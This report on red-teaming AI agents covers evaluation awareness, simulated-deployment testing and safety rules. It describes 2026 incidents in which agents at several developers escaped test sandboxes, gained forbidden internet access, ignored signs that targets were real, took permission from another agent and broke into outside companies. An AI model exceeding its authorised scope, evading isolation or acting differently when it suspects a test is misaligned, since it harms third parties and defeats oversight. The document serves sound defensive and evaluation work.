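AISI's result may instead have been too unfavourable. It gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. AISI says it is unclear how this affected Astra's actions and is running further experiments. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes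 that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake would still be unsafe, because it could be wrong. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before going beyond their authorised scope.

### Scenarios built from real usage

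The most direct remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of each kind of traditional test as a test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was at most 2.6 times the rate for real ones.

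The retailer could do the same with last month's customer emails. It could add the false supervisor's note to a few of them and let the agent reply in a copy of the order system that contains realistic purchases.

The copy is hard to build well because the simulated tools must give consistent answers when, for example, an agent looks up an order, changes it and looks it up again. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools. For internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues gave that model the original conversation, the relevant code and other records. A judge then tried to pick the real transcript from pairs containing one real and one simulated transcript. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked those materials. In the later test of Astra, the error rate was 42.6%.

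A model can recognise a test by its unusual task, even when the setting is realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of the coding assistant Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best of the models they tested picked out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time. But the models could recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. When they could reason first, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted in 17.1% of these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Neither committed sabotage, but this would be stronger evidence if neither had suspected a test.

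A simulation based on ordinary conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A company can add scenarios based on past incidents, and OpenAI reports that improving its models on such tests made them safer in real use. These scenarios work best for finding repeats of known failures, so testers still need to invent others for dangers that haven't occurred yet.

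### Comparing the test with live behaviour

A company can check whether its tests are realistic by using them to predict how often a model will misbehave, then measuring the rate in the same way after release. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, their simulated tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

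Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, rather than to the model reacting to being tested. A gap between test and live behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model recognised the test.

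The comparison also comes too late to prevent harm from the first release, and it cannot reveal anything that monitoring misses in both settings. Outside evaluators also rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead and found that forecasts based on it were less accurate but still informative.

### What to put in the report

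Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness alongside safety results. A useful report would state how often the model appeared to recognise the test, how the testers judged this, and how often the model misbehaved with and without signs of awareness.

A model that recognises tests can misbehave much more often in real use than its test results suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real cases, recognises a share *a* of otherwise similar tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tests will then show a rate of *r*(1 − *a*), so the real rate is the observed rate divided by (1 − *a*). The real rate is twice the observed rate if the model recognises half the tests, and twenty times the observed rate if it recognises 95% of them.

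When a test finds no failures, any runs in which the model recognised the test in effect reduce the sample size. A hundred clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a real failure rate of up to about 3%. If the model recognised that it was being tested in half of those runs, only fifty are informative, and the limit rises to about 6%.

Nobody knows the true value of *a*, because a model doesn't always write it down when it recognizes a test. Discarding the runs in which it does doesn't fully solve this. The model may suspect a test most often when the temptation is most blatant, so mainly the milder cases would remain. If awareness is too common, it may be best to report that the test can't answer the question. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

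### When suspicion changes nothing

In many red-team exercises, it makes little difference whether the model suspects that it is being tested. If a separate filter screens the kettle email before the agent reads it, the agent's suspicion can't affect whether the filter blocks the email. Nor does it affect the rule that refunds go only to the original card.

Even when the agent itself has to resist the attack, a fraudster can send the same email as the red team, so if the wording of the false note makes the agent suspicious in the exercise, it should do the same in a real fraud. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about tasks in general. They say suspicion would also arise in real use if it comes from the task itself, but not if it comes from unrealistic surroundings. An attack that succeeds on a suspicious agent will probably work on an unsuspecting one too. A failed attack on a copy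 of the agent is weaker evidence, because an empty order history may have made the copy more careful. The retailer can repeat a sample of the failed attacks on the live agent during an attack week, using the red team's established customer accounts.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested also matters little if the red team has instructed it to misbehave to see whether the analysts notice. The exercise tests the analysts, so the agent only has to carry out its instructions convincingly.

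The result is much more doubtful when the retailer wants to know what the agent does on its own initiative. The agent might issue refunds it shouldn't to close complaints faster, or conceal a mistake from its supervisor. No outsider's email triggers this behaviour, and it may depend on whether the agent expects anyone to check. A test that gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave can reveal this behaviour but can't rule it out, so the retailer should also examine a random sample of the agent's ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise.

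## How is an exercise kept from harming real systems and people?

Attacking a live system gives more trustworthy results than attacking a copy, but it can do real damage. If the retailer's red team attacks the live refund agent, a mistake could send a stranger's money to the wrong account or reveal a customer's address. Companies limit these dangers with written rules of engagement and people who can stop the exercise. When the attacker is an AI system, they also need technical barriers. In 2026, AI agents under test at four companies got past such barriers, or faced none, and broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

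### Rules of engagement

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's red teams may attack only systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They never have access to real customer data, and if they find a weakness that might expose it, they must make sure they don't touch that data. To keep exercises realistic, they create and attack synthetic accounts.

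The retailer could copy most of these rules, but not the one about ownership, because it rents its model. It would need written permission from the model's supplier and from any payment or delivery company whose systems the attack might reach. To protect customers, it can add fictional customers and addresses to the order system. A red teamer can then demonstrate the weakness by getting the agent to reveal one of those addresses, without seeing a real customer's address.

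Google requires its red teams to keep a log, which helps defenders recognise an exercise and review it afterwards. The log is also an audit trail that protects live systems, data and the red teamers themselves. If a customer's refund disappears during the retailer's attack week, the log can show whether the red team was responsible.

In an unannounced exercise, the analysts can't see the red team's attack log, so the control team has to check each serious alarm against it. This works only if the red team records its attacks as it makes them. The rules should also name at least two people who can stop the exercise, so that one is always reachable. Sinha and colleagues add that the rules should set out when the two sides will disclose and repair weaknesses, and when the testers may publish.

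These limits make an exercise less realistic, since criminals do bribe employees and break in through suppliers. The red team's report should therefore list the routes the rules excluded. Otherwise, a manager may assume the team tried them and failed.

### When to pause or reveal a secret exercise

The ECB's guidance describes several situations in which a secret test can't simply carry on:

- A real attack begins during the test. The control team may have to reveal the test so that the defenders can tell the two apart, and it can postpone the rest.
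- The defenders are about to overreact, for example by shutting down an essential service.
- The simulated attack itself endangers an essential service. The ECB advises ending the secret attack on the systems concerned and telling the defenders, who can then prevent damage or suggest a safer method. Attacks on other systems may stay secret.
- The defenders have called in the police, a government authority or another company, and the control team could not prevent it. The test should stop immediately, and the control team should reveal at least part of it.

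The guidance is strictest about outsiders, because they haven't agreed to take part and a false emergency wastes their time. If one of the retailer's analysts reports the kettle email to the police, the control team should call the police at once to explain that it was a test, even if this ends the exercise.

The leader of the control team suspends the test, and the team then considers whether a pause would be enough. If the test can continue only with the defenders' knowledge, the authority's test manager has to approve the change. An AI developer has no such official, so it should let someone who didn't plan the exercise and has no stake in finishing it decide whether to restart.

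These rules assume that somebody in charge knows where the attack has gone. In the incidents of 2026, nobody did.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins during tests of three Claude models. The tests ran in, or connected to, an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about how the environment was set up.

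The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them until Anthropic checked its records, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the organisations had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In the most serious incident, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

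Spot checks would probably have missed all this. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six, and even a sample of one run in ten would have had a 53% chance of missing them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

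Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations to follow new rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

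### Twenty-three days at OpenAI

OpenAI had tested its isolation before relying on it. Its agents worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments walled off from other systems. These had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report show that staff had several chances to intervene:

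| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
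| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the shared service out of action | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted its security evaluations the day before |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
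| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as describing signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, when the monitoring worked and the responders identified the right evaluation, but the advice was to let the run continue. The alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and 23 days before OpenAI connected the two. Better detection would not have changed that advice, so OpenAI needed a rule that an agent outside its permitted area must stop, however dangerous or harmless the on-call staff think it is.

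Hugging Face had no way to tell that the attack came from a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. The two companies linked the attack to the test after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. A company that tests AI agents could speed this up by publishing a 24-hour contact for anyone who suspects that one of its exercises has reached them.

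OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models during evaluations and reinforcement learning whenever the models can use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company.

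### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Much less is publicly known about how Meta handled the incident, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

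Willison also describes how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May. Google confirmed this publicly in September. The four-month gap doesn't show when Google found out, or whether it had told the three companies earlier.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors behind the Meta and Anthropic incidents with OpenAI's case, in which an agent got online through a previously unknown weakness. These failures need different precautions. Somebody should have checked whether Irregular's environment had internet access before the tests began. OpenAI had checked its sandbox, so it needed further barriers and live monitoring in case the sandbox failed.

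According to Willison, Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Sharing a contractor is risky because its mistakes can affect several companies' tests. A contract should state who checks the isolation before each test, who watches the exercise and who informs any victims. Anthropic is approaching its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible for any developer, because the contractor can't see everything the developer has told the model.

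### Limits that an AI attacker cannot ignore

A human red teamer who accidentally accesses someone else's website can recognise the mistake, stop and phone somebody. They could be dismissed or prosecuted if they carried on. An AI agent may wrongly conclude that the website is part of the exercise, or carry on even after recognising that it is real.

The three models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but a month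 later it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

At OpenAI, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part. A human team would know that only a named person can widen the scope of an exercise, but an agent may accept permission from anyone who offers it.

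Clear instructions still help. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. But companies run these tests thousands of times. If one run in 1,000 leaves its permitted area, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 runs will do so. Even if the rate is a hundred times lower, the chance is about 5%.

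Anthropic's rules for its testing partners combine instructions with technical limits. By default, a cybersecurity test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. Before the test, testers should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

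The retailer could apply the same approach if it used an AI agent to attack its refund agent:

| Written rule | Technical limit |
|---|---|
| Attack only the refund agent | The attacker's network connection reaches the refund agent and nothing else |
| Keep all money inside the company | The payment software sends refunds from exercise accounts only to accounts that the retailer owns |
| Leave real customers alone | When it serves an exercise account, the refund agent can open only invented customers' records |
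| Stop at the edge of the permitted area | A monitor blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a named person |
| Record everything | The network and payment software write the log, and the attacker can't change it |

The wording of the instructions also matters. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a tester wrongly tells the model it has no internet access, the model may treat any real system it reaches as part of the simulation. Invented names can cause the same confusion. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so testers should check that the names they invent are not already in use.

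Impossible tasks are another danger, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules may look for a way around them. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. Some tasks that models have failed to solve should still be kept, since the hardest tasks measure the most capable models. Anthropic has also added a deliberately broken task to its pre-release tests, with no solution inside the permitted area, to see what a model does. Its earlier tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

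Live monitoring has to be fast. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, so OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves little margin. Blocking an action before it happens is safer, although false alarms will interrupt some valid tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to recognise.

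Some evaluations need internet access, and preventing harm then depends mainly on monitoring. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Telling a model the limits on its actions may reveal that it is being tested. A company that wants to see how a model behaves without such warnings should use a sealed simulation, and it should state the limits explicitly whenever the model could reach real systems or people.

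### Protecting the testers

Violent, sexual or hateful material can harm the red teamers who have to examine it. Sinha and colleagues compare this risk to the one content moderators face, and recommend limiting testers' exposure and providing recovery services.

A company can use software to sort a model's answers, so that people see only those that need human judgement. The software may discard answers containing an unfamiliar kind of harm that a person would have recognised, so testers should still check a small sample of the discarded answers. The company can also show images small, blurred or in grey at first, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and let testers refuse a subject without giving a reason.

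Junior staff may find it hard to refuse work with harmful content. Everyone Ren and colleagues interviewed, mostly junior testers, had handled harmful AI-generated content. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that related work, such as checking AI systems for bias, often falls to people from marginalised groups, may not be recognised by managers, and can lead to emotional strain and burnout. A company should count recovery time as part of the job, or the people least able to complain will do the most harmful work.

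Testers also face legal risk, because breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries. An employee needs written authorisation that names the targets, methods and dates. Outsiders are more exposed. Sinha and colleagues say the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. They want companies to offer reasonable legal protection through bug bounties and research exemptions, and to let testers publish weaknesses after a grace period. In return, testers should keep to the agreed limits and disclosure procedure.

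A company can give permission only for its own systems, so this protection ends when an agent breaks into somebody else's. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. However, The Record reported when OpenAI came forward that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Contracts for testing AI agents should therefore state who pays for damage to third parties and who defends an individual tester who followed the rules. The log can help that tester show which actions a person ordered and which the agent took by itself.
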